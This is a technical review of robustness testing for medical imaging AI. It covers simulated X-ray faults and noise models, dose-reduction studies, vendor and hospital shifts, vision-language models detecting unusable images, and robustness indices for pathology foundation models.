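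Hospitals record why radiographers discard images, and with digital systems the main reason is poor positioning, the first row of the table. In the Ghanaian audit, cut-off anatomy, positioning and beam centring caused 86.5% of rejections. *Digital radiography reject analysis* attributes 86% to 93% of rejected images at two New Zealand departments to positioning, and only 4% to 5% to wrong exposure. Both audits cover all parts of the body. By contrast, under- and overexposure together caused 60% of rejections in a Nigerian audit of photographic film, which Dasegowda, Kalra and colleagues (2023) review in *Suboptimal Chest Radiography and Artificial Intelligence*. Digital systems can correct the greys after the exposure, so a wrong setting ruins fewer images. As Dasegowda and colleagues point out, the same software cannot repair an image in which the patient is turned, the breath is shallow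 or part of the lung is cut off.

Rejected films seldom reach a diagnostic model, so the films that radiographers accept matter more, and few of these are perfect. In one study that Dasegowda and colleagues cite, only 4% of children's chest films met every quality criterion, and in another only 17% of films did. Yet most audits put the rejection rate for chest films between 4% and 15%. The criteria are strict, and many failures would not mislead anyone. In the second study, 83% of the films failed because the beam was wider than necessary, which mainly exposes the patient to extra radiation. But 27% of the films in that study showed a rotated patient, and about half of the children's films in the first were not taken at the peak of the breath.

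### Why uniform noise misrepresents underexposure

Photons reach a detector at random. If a pixel receives $N$ photons on average, repeated exposures produce counts that follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{N}$. The noise relative to the signal is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{N}}{N} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With 10,000 photons, the standard deviation is 100, or 1% of the count. If the radiographer uses a quarter of the exposure, 2,500 photons arrive and the standard deviation is 50, so the noise rises to 2%.

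The photon count varies across a chest film, however, because the lungs are mostly air and let many photons through, while the heart and spine stop most of them. As an invented example, suppose that at normal exposure a pixel in the lung receives 10,000 photons and a pixel behind the heart receives 400. A tester then imitates the underexposed film by adding Gaussian noise of equal strength everywhere. Displayed brightness roughly follows the logarithm of the photon count, so equal noise in brightness corresponds to about the same percentage of noise in the photon count in every region. The squares of independent noise levels add, so raising the lung's noise from 1% to 2% requires adding 1.73% noise.

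| Region | Normal exposure | Quarter exposure | Normal exposure plus uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Behind the heart | 5% | 10% | 5.3% |

The simulated film matches the real one in the lung, but the region behind the heart has hardly changed in the simulation, so a pneumonia there could disappear in the real underexposed film and stay visible in the simulated one. If the tester matched the noise behind the heart instead, the lungs would have 8.7% noise rather than the correct 2%.

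A common remedy is to make the noise depend on the signal. *Denoise X* (2026), which trains a network to remove grain from chest films, uses the standard formula:

$$I_{\text{noisy}} = \frac{\text{Poisson}(\alpha I)}{\alpha} + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $I$ is a pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is the number of photons that corresponds to full brightness. The second term is the detector's electronic noise, which doesn't shrink when the exposure does, so it matters most where few photons arrive.

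The formula describes raw detector data, but researchers often apply it to finished films. Bone is white and lung is dark on these films, so unless they reverse the greys first, the formula assigns the most photons to the places that received the fewest. The result can still look plausible, because the spread of the added noise grows with $\sqrt{I}$ and bright regions therefore get more noise. But a heart with a brightness of 0.8 gets only twice as much noise as a lung with a brightness of 0.2, whereas in the example above it had five times as much. *WE‐UNet* uses the same model to simulate dose reductions of 70% to 90% on public chest films, and it acknowledges that the pixel values of these processed images have no direct linear relationship to photon counts. For CT, *A Comparative Analysis of CT Degradation for LDCT Nodule Classification using Radiomics* (2026) describes plain Poisson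 noise as an oversimplification even when researchers add it to data closer to the scanner's measurements.

Medical physicists have better methods for simulating a lower radiation dose. For chest tomosynthesis, which builds slices from several low-dose X-rays, *Effect of Radiation Dose Level on Accuracy and Precision* describes adding noise to the raw data. The noise's power spectrum, which measures how much of it is coarse and how much is fine, is matched to test exposures from the detector. *Method for simulating dose reduction in digital mammography using the Anscombe transformation* applies a transformation that makes the noise variance constant, adds noise, and then reverses the transformation, so the added noise depends on the local signal. Both methods need test exposures from the machine, which public collections of chest films don't normally include.

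Manufacturers also remove noise before the image leaves the machine, which makes real images harder to simulate. Dasegowda and colleagues describe one commercial system that uses a neural network to reduce noise two- to fourfold. To imitate images from such a machine, a benchmark designer would need to know what noise remains. *Quantitative evaluation of a deep learning‐based noise reduction algorithm in digital radiography* describes a way to measure it. The researchers X-rayed a dummy chest three times at each of three exposures (the bedside standard, 20% of it and 10% of it) and subtracted one image from another, which cancelled out the anatomy and left only the random noise.

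### Simulated dose cuts and diagnosis

Erenstein, Krijnen and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence*, based their noise on this kind of measurement. They took 15 images of a dummy torso at different tube settings and measured how noise rose with the grey value, which is higher in denser regions. They then imitated dose cuts of 50% and 75% by adding noise to hospital X-rays separately for each band of grey values. They tested how well networks trained on the original X-rays detected seven findings, using images of either 254 × 305 or 127 × 152 pixels.

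The noise hardly changed the network's AUROC, which shifted by 0.005 on average at the larger size and 0.002 at the smaller. The biggest change in the results table was for pneumonia, where AUROC fell from 0.777 to 0.760. Only 6 of the 28 comparisons were statistically significant, and in two of those the network did slightly better on the noisier films.

Resizing probably explains most of this. Shrinking a film from 2,500 pixels across to 250 makes each new pixel the average of 100 old ones. This cuts independent noise to a tenth, so the 10% noise behind the heart becomes 1%. In practice, noise in neighbouring pixels is partly correlated, so averaging removes somewhat less. If a tester instead adds 10% noise after resizing, that noise level corresponds to 100 photons per new pixel, or one per original pixel.

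Jiu, Nijjer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation*, report much larger losses. They set the photon count per pixel to $1000/s^2$, where $s$ is a severity from 1 to 10, so doubling the severity doubles the relative noise. The count falls from 1,000 photons, which they call a realistic low dose, to 10. At 10 photons, the AUROC for telling pneumothorax from atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) fell from 0.737 to 0.382, which is worse than chance. They tested electronic noise separately, up to a standard deviation as large as the whole range from black to white. At that level, the overlap between the models' lung outlines and the true lungs fell to 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match.

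These results are compatible with Erenstein's because the two experiments cover different exposures. Erenstein's 75% cut leaves a quarter of a normal dose, while the most extreme setting in Jiu's experiment leaves a hundredth of a low dose. Jiu and colleagues call their highest quantum-noise settings stress tests rather than models of routine exposure, and they acknowledge that they set the scale with rule-of-thumb constants on processed images. Some of their scores also change in odd directions. For example, heart outlines were slightly better at 10 photons than on clean films.

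For ordinary underexposure, the phantom-based result is the better guide, at least for small images and the seven findings tested. It provides little evidence about hairline findings such as pneumothorax. Erenstein and colleagues excluded it because about 30% of a sample of pneumothorax films showed a chest drain, and a network can learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease.

### Rotation, breath, devices and cropped lungs

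Noise, blur and contrast corruptions change pixel values but leave the anatomy in place, whereas rotation of the patient changes where the anatomy appears. When a patient in intensive care slumps to one side, the beam crosses the chest at a different angle, so the heart's shadow falls over a different part of the lung and one lung can look darker than the other. Rotating the finished image by ten degrees produces neither effect. A viewer could undo that rotation by tilting the screen, but could not correct the patient's position after the X-ray was taken.

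A shallow breath also changes the anatomy. The lungs are smaller, their bases are denser and the heart looks wider. These changes can resemble pneumonia, fluid or an enlarged heart, so a model may understandably raise its probabilities for those conditions. Blur or grain is unlikely to cause that mistake. Tubes, wires and necklaces can hide a finding or look like one, and they can also reveal the diagnosis, as the chest drains do.

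Cropping is easier to simulate because a program only has to cut off the edge of the image, but the crop may remove the finding that the label describes. For example, a small pneumothorax often collects at the top of the lung, which a crop may cut off. A random crop may also remove only shoulder and background, which would make the test too easy. A realistic simulation has to find the lungs first and then cut off a known amount of them.

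Erenstein and colleagues also have some evidence about how much these faults matter, although they did not set out to study them. When they separated the films by beam direction, the AUROC differed between PA and AP films by 0.087 on average, many times the effect of the dose cuts. The largest gap was 0.189, for enlarged hearts. They then checked 100 random films of each kind and found visible acquisition faults, such as rotation, poor inspiration or missing anatomy, in 15 PA films and 52 AP films. They found lines and wires in 13 PA films and 73 AP films.

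The gap reflects more than image quality. AP patients were older and usually sicker, and AP films magnify the heart because it lies farther from the detector. A benchmark that added noise to these films without accounting for how the radiographer took them would still have missed the largest difference in the data.

CT might offer a way to simulate such faults. A CT scan is a three-dimensional map of the chest, and a program can project X-rays through it from any angle to produce an artificial radiograph. Rotating the scan first would produce a film of a rotated patient, and the tester could check its label against the CT. In *Anatomically decomposed computed tomography projections as scalable supervision for bone suppression*, Angaitkar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) create projections of this kind to train models that remove ribs from chest films. Even after a network had adjusted the projections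 to look more real, their lung fields scored 23.6 on the paper's measure of sharpness, compared with 291 for real films. A model tested on such images would have to cope with the missing detail as well as the rotation, so the fair comparison is between a straight and a rotated projection of the same scan. A shallow breath would be harder to simulate, because the program would have to deform the lungs rather than just rotate the scan.

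### Processing variants and the choice of network

Anand, Krithivasan and Roy (2024), in *RoMIA*, state openly which corruption stands for which fault. Brightness and contrast represent the settings of the imaging equipment, and blur represents a patient who moves. Three further transformations (glare, tilt and moiré, a pattern of false stripes) represent a photograph of a film. RoMIA is a method for making classifiers sturdier, and it has three steps:

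- During training, a program replaces some of the films (25% worked best) with transformed copies.
- The developer then trains the model briefly on 500 films from another source, blended with films from the original one.
- Before each diagnosis, a filter removes the finest detail from the image.

Anand and colleagues tested six networks on smartphone photographs of chest films from *CheXphoto* (Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2020). Without RoMIA, the networks' AUROC was 10% to 14% lower on the photographs than on the original digital films. RoMIA recovered 3% to 5% and cut misclassifications by 22.6% on average. Glare, moiré and tilt were the most useful transformations in training, though Anand and colleagues note that this may be because they tested on photographs. It is still unclear whether training with brightness, contrast and blur prepares a model for different equipment settings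 or moving patients, because no film in the test isolated either fault.

Filtering out a large share of the fine detail did little harm on clean films, which agrees with the finding that grain hardly matters at low resolution. But most of the five conditions in the test, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lung, show up as large features, and the same filter could erase the thin edge of a pneumothorax.

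Chan, in *Vision Transformers are More Robust to Real-World Medical Image Variations*, compared a convolutional network, DenseNet121, with a vision transformer, DeiT-B, on 25,596 test films. The two had similar AUROCs on the unaltered films, 0.78 to 0.79. Chan then inverted the greys, flipped and rotated the films, and changed their brightness, contrast and size. The transformer had a significantly higher AUROC under most of these changes, and its predictions changed less under all of them.

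Chan describes the changes as clinically encountered variations in processing, and some of them are. For example, a file's header specifies whether low values mean black or white, and software that ignores it will show the film in negative. But few hospitals will ever send a model an upside-down chest X-ray, and the test did not run the same exposure through two manufacturers' software, which would have studied processing directly. Still, the result agrees with other comparisons. The transformer in MedMNIST-C also lost the least performance under corruption, and *Analyzing to discover origins of CNNs and ViT architectures in medical images* found transformers more robust when images were corrupted or partly covered, although convolutional networks did better on clean ones. Together these results are reasonable evidence about computed changes to finished images, but none of the comparisons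 tests the effect of a turned patient or a shallow breath.

### Generic and medical perturbations in MedFM-Robust

*MedFM-Robust*, published in May 2026, is a benchmark of 40 perturbations, 12 generic and 28 specific to particular imaging modalities. The generic ones are three kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, brightness, contrast, JPEG compression, pixelation, rotation, scaling and shifting. The others include metal streaks in CT and bubbles in endoscopy. For X-rays they include scatter, exposure variation and grid patterns, all real faults from the table above. A program adjusts each perturbation until the damaged image's similarity to the original, measured by SSIM, falls within one of five bands.

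The SSIM bands may be harsh for X-ray noise. The mildest one runs from 0.90 to 0.98, while the simulated 75% dose cut in the phantom-based experiment left the SSIM above 0.992. The comparison is rough because SSIM depends on image size and on how the software computes it, but it suggests that even the benchmark's lowest noise level is stronger than an ordinary underexposure.

The benchmark's main argument for medical perturbations comes from segmentation, where a model has to outline an organ or a lesion. Nine of the 15 most damaging perturbations were modality-specific, and *MedFM-Robust* concludes that standard benchmarks may underestimate the risks of deployment. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how many of each kind were in the running. Modality-specific perturbations make up 70% of the full list, so a random draw from all 40 would put ten or eleven of them in the top 15.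 (The segmentation tests used 19 types, and each dataset received only those that suited it.)

The average losses are more mixed. The table shows how far the overlap between the predicted and true outlines fell, in points out of 100, averaged over the published results for 11 combinations of model and training method.

| Images | Generic perturbations | Modality-specific perturbations |
|---|---|---|
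| Skin lesions | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Brain MRI | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Optic disc | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Optic cup | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Endoscopy | 4.2 | 3.4 |

For the two eye datasets, the medical perturbations did more harm than the generic ones in all 11 combinations. For brain MRI and endoscopy, the generic perturbations did more harm in 10 of the 11. For skin lesions, the result depended mostly on the model. A generic sweep can therefore understate the danger for one kind of image and overstate it for another. None of the segmentation datasets contained chest X-rays, so these results don't show which type of perturbation would do more harm there.

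The tests of vision-language models do include X-ray perturbations, and blur did more harm than X-ray artefacts when models answered questions about images. The similarity bands were meant to make such comparisons fair, but *MedFM-Robust* notes that some perturbations never reach the strongest band because the program stops after a set number of attempts. The ranking also changes with the task. When models had to mark where a finding lies, compression artefacts and Gaussian noise did the most damage, each lowering scores by about 33 points.

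### Vision-language models and unusable images

A model that answers in words could, in principle, refuse to read a bad film. *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* (Cheng, Ong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could diagnose through mild damage and notice severe damage. The study used 200 images each of brain MRI, chest X-rays and optical coherence tomography (OCT), which scans the layers of the retina. Half the images were normal and half diseased. The five artefacts applied were noise, motion, a bias field, cropping and rotation. The weak version of each was meant to leave the image readable and the strong version to make diagnosis impossible.

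The models were GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2, BiomedCLIP and MedGemma. Newer general-purpose models have replaced most of these, so the scores don't describe current systems.

| | Brain MRI | OCT | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, unaltered images | 0.645 | 0.602 | 0.604 |
| Relative change with weak artefacts | −3.34% | −9.06% | −10.46% |
| Share of strong artefacts flagged | 0.194 | 0.128 | 0.115 |

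Half of the images were normal, so guessing would score 0.5, and the average model did little better than that even on clean images. BiomedCLIP is more informative because it scored 0.760 on the clean X-rays. Weak noise reduced its score to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. The Claude models became more sensitive but less accurate on damaged X-rays, which in a hospital would mean more false alarms on the worst films. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models mistook artefacts for lesions, since pneumonia shows up as pale patches in a dark lung.

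Weak artefacts sometimes improved performance. Cropping raised one Claude version's accuracy on brain tumours by 13.3%, probably because it removed empty background. GPT-4o improved by 8.9% with an added bias field, possibly because it refused to answer less often. Refusals counted as wrong answers, so part of a robustness score can reflect how often a model refuses rather than how well it interprets images.

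The same problem affects the detection of unusable images. A prompt that allowed only the answers "diseased" or "normal" gave the model little room to say that an image was unusable. With free answers, one Claude version's detection rate on damaged brain scans rose from 0.051 to 0.629. The earlier Claude version flagged none of the strongly rotated MRI scans, but strong rotation is an odd test of unusability because a radiologist would turn such a scan the right way up and read it.

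For chest X-rays, the main weakness is the choice of artefacts. The list includes a bias field, a slow drift in brightness across the image that is typical of MRI. On an X-ray this resembles the effect of a tilted grid, but the list omits scatter, shallow breath and patient rotation. Age or image style could also help a model recognise the COVID-19 cases, because the normal and pneumonia cases came from children aged one to five at a single centre in Guangzhou, while the COVID-19 cases came from other public collections.

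Cheng and colleagues included one set of images with real damage, photographs of the retina from 147 Chinese hospitals. Ophthalmologists had already marked some of them as ungradable. Most models lost accuracy on the poorer photographs that were still readable, and MedGemma's accuracy fell by 41%. Yet MedGemma flagged 78% of the ungradable ones, a far higher rate than the averages for simulated artefacts. The comparison is loose because it involves different images and only one model. The study had no chest X-rays with real damage, so the 0.115 in the table is based entirely on simulated damage.

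## What changes when the scanner or the hospital changes

Two manufacturers' X-ray machines can show the same lungs in different shades of grey. Radiologists adjust to this easily, but a classifier trained on one manufacturer's images may make more errors on the other's, even when those images are sharp, well exposed and correctly positioned.

### How machines and hospitals differ

Each X-ray detector has its own response curve, which relates the radiation reaching a point to the number the machine records there. The manufacturer's software then sharpens the image, suppresses noise and redistributes the grey levels. Doses also vary between departments, and pixel sizes vary between detectors. CT scanners calibrate their output, so a given tissue has roughly the same value on all of them. Ordinary X-ray systems follow no such universal standard, as Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in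 *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction*.

The obvious way to measure the effect of all this is to train a model at one hospital and test it at another. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, did so with classifiers trained on chest films from Boston. (The classifiers did not read the films directly. They used each film's similarity to a fixed set of other films.)

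| Where the test films came from | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stanford, California | −0.077 |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH), USA | −0.040 |
| Alicante, Spain | −0.001 (not significant) |
| Hanoi, Vietnam | +0.009 (not significant) |
| Phu Tho, Vietnam (children) | −0.151 |

The classifiers did no worse on films from Spain or Hanoi, but considerably worse on films from California. Equipment may explain some of this, but so may other differences. Children's chests differ from adults', which probably accounts for much of the largest drop. Label quality also varies. When a radiologist checked one named finding per film, the answer matched the dataset's label on 63% of the NIH films and 86% of the Hanoi films. A model can therefore lose points on the NIH films for disagreeing with a wrong label. The radiologist's answers can be wrong too, since two radiologists agreed on only 74% of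 the films that both read. The averages covered different findings in different datasets, because each included only findings with at least 20 positive films in that dataset.

### Three ways to compare machines

Researchers can separate the machine from the rest of the hospital to different degrees, depending on what they hold fixed.

| Design | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison across sites | The model | Machine, settings, patients, disease rates, labelling |
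| Matched comparison across vendors | Whatever the researchers match, such as diagnosis or age | Machine, and everything they did not match |
| Same specimen or phantom on several devices | The object in the beam | Machine or settings only |

A comparison across sites is a form of external validation, so it shows how well the model performs at the new hospital but not whether the scanner caused any change in performance. Matching patients helps isolate the scanner's effect, but it can account only for recorded characteristics. If one manufacturer's machines are mostly mobile units on intensive care wards, a comparison matched on diagnosis alone will still compare sicker patients with healthier ones.

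Imaging the same object repeatedly removes that problem, but it is hard to do with patients, who would receive extra radiation and would not hold quite the same pose or breath twice. *AdverX-Ray* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) instead imaged a clock on one Philips system at different doses and distances, and trained a network on the images taken at a normal dose from 110 cm. The network was then tested on flagging images taken at other settings as unfamiliar. It did this almost perfectly when only the dose had changed (AUROC 0.995), although a non-specialist usually can't see such differences.

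The same method worked on chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. Trained in turn on machines from five manufacturers, it separated each machine's films from those of other machines with an average AUROC of 0.962. The patients were not matched across machines, so some of this separation may reflect differences between patients. Neither experiment tested diagnosis. The first used images of a clock, so it shows that a change of settings leaves a trace in the image, but not how much that trace matters for diagnosis.

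### Correcting exposure differences between manufacturers

Lu and colleagues measured how a change of scanner affects a model's answers, using a comparison matched on diagnosis. They trained a classifier on images from one reference scanner, froze it, and tested it on images from other scanners. Most of the work concerns mammograms, which the classifier sorted into four classes of breast density, from A (mostly fat) to D (extremely dense). A smaller experiment concerns pneumonia on chest X-rays.

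On mammograms from one unfamiliar scanner, the Senograph 2000D, the classifier's AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance. The breast tissue occupied only a narrow part of the machine's range of values, so it appeared as a flat grey. Restricting the range to the display window raised the AUROC to 0.80. Apart from cutting off extreme values, a display window adjusts the image linearly, and Lu and colleagues argue that this is not enough because the machines respond nonlinearly to exposure.

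Their remedy, Global Deep Curve Estimation (GDCE), bends the greys of the whole image along a smooth curve. A small network looks at the image and chooses a series of coefficients $\alpha_n$ between −1 and 1. The program then applies them one after another to every pixel:

$$I_n = I_{n-1} + \alpha_n I_{n-1}(1-I_{n-1})$$

Here $I$ is brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose the first two coefficients are both 0.4. A mid-grey of 0.5 rises to 0.6 and then to 0.696, while pure black and pure white don't change. A negative coefficient darkens the greys and also leaves black and white unchanged. GDCE changes all pixels of a given brightness by the same amount, so it can't draw in a lesion or retouch one small area, as a more flexible network might.

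During training, GDCE adjusts its coefficients until the frozen classifier labels images from the new scanner correctly and the images' basic visual features resemble those from the reference scanner. After correction, the AUROC rose to 0.89 on the Senograph but stayed at 0.90 on a third scanner, the Clearview CSm. On the Clearview, GDCE improved results for the two middle density classes but worsened them for the extreme classes, A and D, probably because it had no training images of those two classes from that machine.

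The table below shows the results for pneumonia. The last column is calculated from the published figures, using the fact that each test set had 100 films with pneumonia and 100 without. Precision is the share of flagged films that show pneumonia, and recall is another name for sensitivity.

| Films | Precision | Recall | False alarms per 100 films without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scanner, uncorrected | 55.3% | 97.0% | about 78 |
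| Unfamiliar scanner, corrected | 71.0% | 73.3% | about 30 |
| Reference scanner | 75.4% | 74.4% | about 24 |

Without correction, the classifier labelled nearly every film as pneumonia. The correction brought it close to its behaviour on the reference scanner, but it then missed about 27 cases in 100, up from 3. Lu and colleagues give no AUROC for pneumonia, so it's unclear whether GDCE helped the classifier rank the films or simply lowered its probabilities. If it only lowered them, the hospital could get the same result by raising the threshold without changing the images. The two groups of films also only roughly represent two manufacturers, because Lu and colleagues told the scanners apart by pixel spacing (0.171 and 0.143).

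The new scanners were "unseen" only in the sense that the classifier had not been trained on their images. GDCE had been trained on 400 labelled images from each available class on each scanner, and a hospital that has just installed a machine would have to collect and label such images first. The display window used no labels, so the rise from 0.80 to 0.89 with GDCE may be due partly to the labels and partly to its nonlinearity. Training a linear correction on the same labelled images would separate the two effects.

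Even so, the experiment is good evidence that changing the overall curve of greys can by itself degrade a classifier's performance, because the patients, labels and anatomy stayed the same. Of the 13 chest X-ray corruptions in MedMNIST-C, gamma correction is the closest to this kind of change, since it also shifts the middle greys. Gamma correction doesn't reproduce differences in noise or sharpness, which Lu and colleagues did not study.

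### Reading the manufacturer from a chest X-ray

Many recent medical classifiers are built on a foundation model, a large network trained once on many images. The foundation model converts each image into a list of numbers called features, and a much smaller classifier turns the features into a diagnosis. If the features carry information about the scanner, every classifier built on them can use that information.

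Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested 18 public foundation models on 20,000 chest X-rays from 79 American sites. They trained a linear classifier to predict the manufacturer or the institution from the models' features alone.

| | Number of classes | Accuracy | Accuracy from always naming the commonest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 15 | 85.7% | 31.9% |
| Institution | 37 | 46.6% | 20.3% |

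The manufacturer is easy to predict from the features. The institution is much harder to predict, though accuracy is still well above the baseline. The response curve or processing software may reveal the manufacturer, but differences between patients could also contribute if some manufacturers' machines mostly serve particular wards or age groups. Predicting the manufacturer correctly is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of equipment than the clock experiment, where only the settings differed.

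The problem may extend to CT. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) used features from *VoxelFM*, a CT foundation model, and from competing models to retrieve similar cases, and the models performed near chance. The paper suggests that two scans may resemble each other in feature space because they share a manufacturer or a protocol rather than a disease. It also lists patient demographics and the extent of the imaged region as possible causes, but does not separate the effects of these factors.

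### The Robustness Index

Pathology is a better field for this question because researchers can rescan a preserved specimen. A laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains it and seals it on a glass slide. Anyone can then put that slide through a second scanner, with the tissue, stain and diagnosis unchanged. Testing a different stain takes more work because the laboratory has to stain another slice of the same tissue.

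Most pathology benchmarks still compare hospitals, however, and the best-known measure is the Robustness Index. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced it. They took 2,000 small patches of tissue, covering five types of cancer and five medical centres, and computed the index in four steps:

1. Run every patch through the foundation model to get its features.
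2. For each patch, find the 50 others with the most similar features, its nearest neighbours.
3. Count how many neighbours have the same type of cancer, and how many come from the same centre.
4. Add up both counts over all patches and divide the first by the second.

As a formula, with $y$ for the type of cancer, $c$ for the centre and $k=50$:

$$R_k = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(y_j=y_i)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(c_j=c_i)}$$

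A score above 1 means that sharing a cancer does more than sharing a hospital to bring two patches together. As an invented example, suppose that a patch has these 50 neighbours:

| | Same centre | Other centres |
|---|---|---|
| Same cancer | 20 | 10 |
| Other cancers | 15 | 5 |

Thirty neighbours share its cancer and 35 share its centre, so the index is 30/35, or 0.86. But the 20 neighbours in the top left corner share both, so they count in the numerator and the denominator, and we can't tell which similarity made them neighbours.

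PathoROB, a later benchmark, drops them. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) gives its version of the index, which first excludes neighbours from the same physical unit as the patch and then keeps only the two informative groups:

$$RI = \frac{\text{same cancer, other centre}}{(\text{same cancer, other centre}) + (\text{other cancer, same centre})}$$

In the example this is 10/(10+15), or 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any set of neighbours, the old index is above 1 exactly when the new one is above 0.5, so both identify the same influence as stronger. Their values aren't interchangeable, though, and a model that scores 0.93 in one paper may be less robust than a model that scores 0.76 in another.

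Scores on both indices depend on how a dataset's classes and centres are distributed, as well as on the model. With five equally represented centres, a fifth of a patch's neighbours would share its centre by chance, so the old index could not go much above 5 even if the model's features carried no information about the hospital. De Jong and colleagues write that it would approach infinity for such a model. On the new index, features with no information score 0.5 when two classes of tissue are spread evenly over two centres, and 0.8 when they are spread evenly over five. Scores from datasets with different layouts therefore shouldn't be compared directly, and an average over several datasets is hard to interpret in absolute terms.

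The number of neighbours, $k$, also matters. PathoROB finds the $k$ at which each model best recognises biology, then uses the median of these values for all models. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* follows this procedure but notes that no choice of $k$ is both tailored to each model and comparable across models.

### Scores for 2025 and 2026 models

Of the ten models that de Jong and colleagues tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the first Virchow both scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, below its predecessor's 0.84. A simple classifier could identify the medical centre from Phikon-v2's features with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83%.

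BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, published the PathoROB results in June 2026 with the company Aignostics and other partners. The benchmark covers 20 foundation models and about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. Every model had robustness deficits, and the hospital was readable from the features with 88% to 98% accuracy. According to Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, who cite an earlier version of the study, the models' scores ran from 0.463 to 0.877. (Aignostics also uses the benchmark to promote its own model, Atlas 2, so independent scores are especially useful.)

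*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for ten models before and after further training meant to make them ignore scanner and stain. The table shows seven of them. The average covers three datasets, of which Camelyon, a set of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients, has the widest spread.

| Model | Average, original | Average, retrained | Camelyon, original | Camelyon, retrained |
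|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.019 | 0.702 |
| Phikon | 0.476 | 0.630 | 0.011 | 0.244 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 | 0.885 | 0.382 | 0.872 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.544 | 0.901 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.478 | 0.907 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.799 | 0.935 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.886 | 0.918 | 0.862 | 0.926 |

The mean over all ten models rose from 0.72 to 0.87. None of the five Camelyon centres had contributed to the retraining, so the models did not simply memorise those hospitals. Filiot and colleagues work for Waiv, which releases two of the retrained models, but they used the benchmark's official software with default settings.

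Camelyon also helps separate the scanner's effect from other differences between hospitals. Three of its five centres used the same model of scanner, and the other two each used a different one. In the original Phikon-v2's features, the three centres with the same scanner formed a single cluster, while the other two each formed their own. If differences in staining or patients had dominated, the three centres should have separated too. This covers only five centres and one model, but it suggests that the hospital signature in these features came largely from the scanner.

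Studies agree less about whether bigger models solve the problem. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) summarises earlier studies as finding that features encode the centre and scanner more prominently than the biology, even after training on large and diverse datasets. BIFOLD found that larger models with more diverse training data did best, along with models that also learned from text reports. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve pathology models under eleven perturbations and found that the mid-sized models held up at least as well as the larger ones. Data may matter more than size, but the studies also measured different things, since Yajnik and colleagues altered the images while PathoROB compares images from different hospitals.

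### Does the model use what it knows about the scanner?

A readable signature gives a classifier an opportunity to make mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the classifier takes it. Suppose that a slide has features $z$ on one scanner and $z+d$ on another, where $d$ is the scanner's signature. A linear classifier multiplies the features by a list of weights $w$ to get its score, so the change of scanner alters the score by

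$$w\cdot(z+d) - w\cdot z = w\cdot d$$

A second classifier, trained to recognise scanners, may detect $d$ with near-perfect accuracy. But if the diagnostic classifier has zero weight on the features that make up $d$, $w\cdot d$ is zero and the diagnosis stays the same. A non-zero $w\cdot d$ changes the diagnosis only if it moves the score across the decision threshold.

The danger is greatest when the scanner and the disease are correlated in the training data. If most cancer slides come from a specialist centre and most normal ones from elsewhere, training will reward the classifier for relying on $d$. BIFOLD describes a model that confidently labelled a malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it had associated with healthy tissue.

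Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on prostate biopsies, using nine slides from nine patients, and found that the model with the most recognisable slides was also the most accurate at grading cancer. This was HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue. A classifier could tell from HistoEncoder's features which slide a patch came from 90.3% of the time, and the model's grading accuracy on a slide it hadn't trained on was 59.7%. Virchow2's slides were harder to recognise (81.0%), but its accuracy was only 47.2%. Nine slides from one institution is a small sample, and these were signatures of slides rather than scanners, but the result shows that a readable signature need not go with poor performance.

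De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by the most common diagnosis among its nearest neighbours and, for every wrong answer, checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. With five centres, a fifth of these neighbours should share the patch's centre by chance. The share was higher in every model, and in Phikon-v2 more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the patch. These results link the signature to actual errors. However, a nearest-neighbour classifier compares all features at once, while a trained classifier could learn to disregard the ones that vary with the scanner. The experiment therefore probably overstates the harm to trained classifiers, unless centre and diagnosis are correlated in their training data.

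The gains from retraining also suggest that the average harm may be modest. Phikon-v2's average robustness score rose from 0.469 to 0.806, but its average on Patho-Bench, a collection of diagnostic and prognostic tasks, rose only from 54.1 to 55.8. However, if a task's training and test slides come from the same hospitals, a hospital signature does little damage, so removing it brings little benefit.

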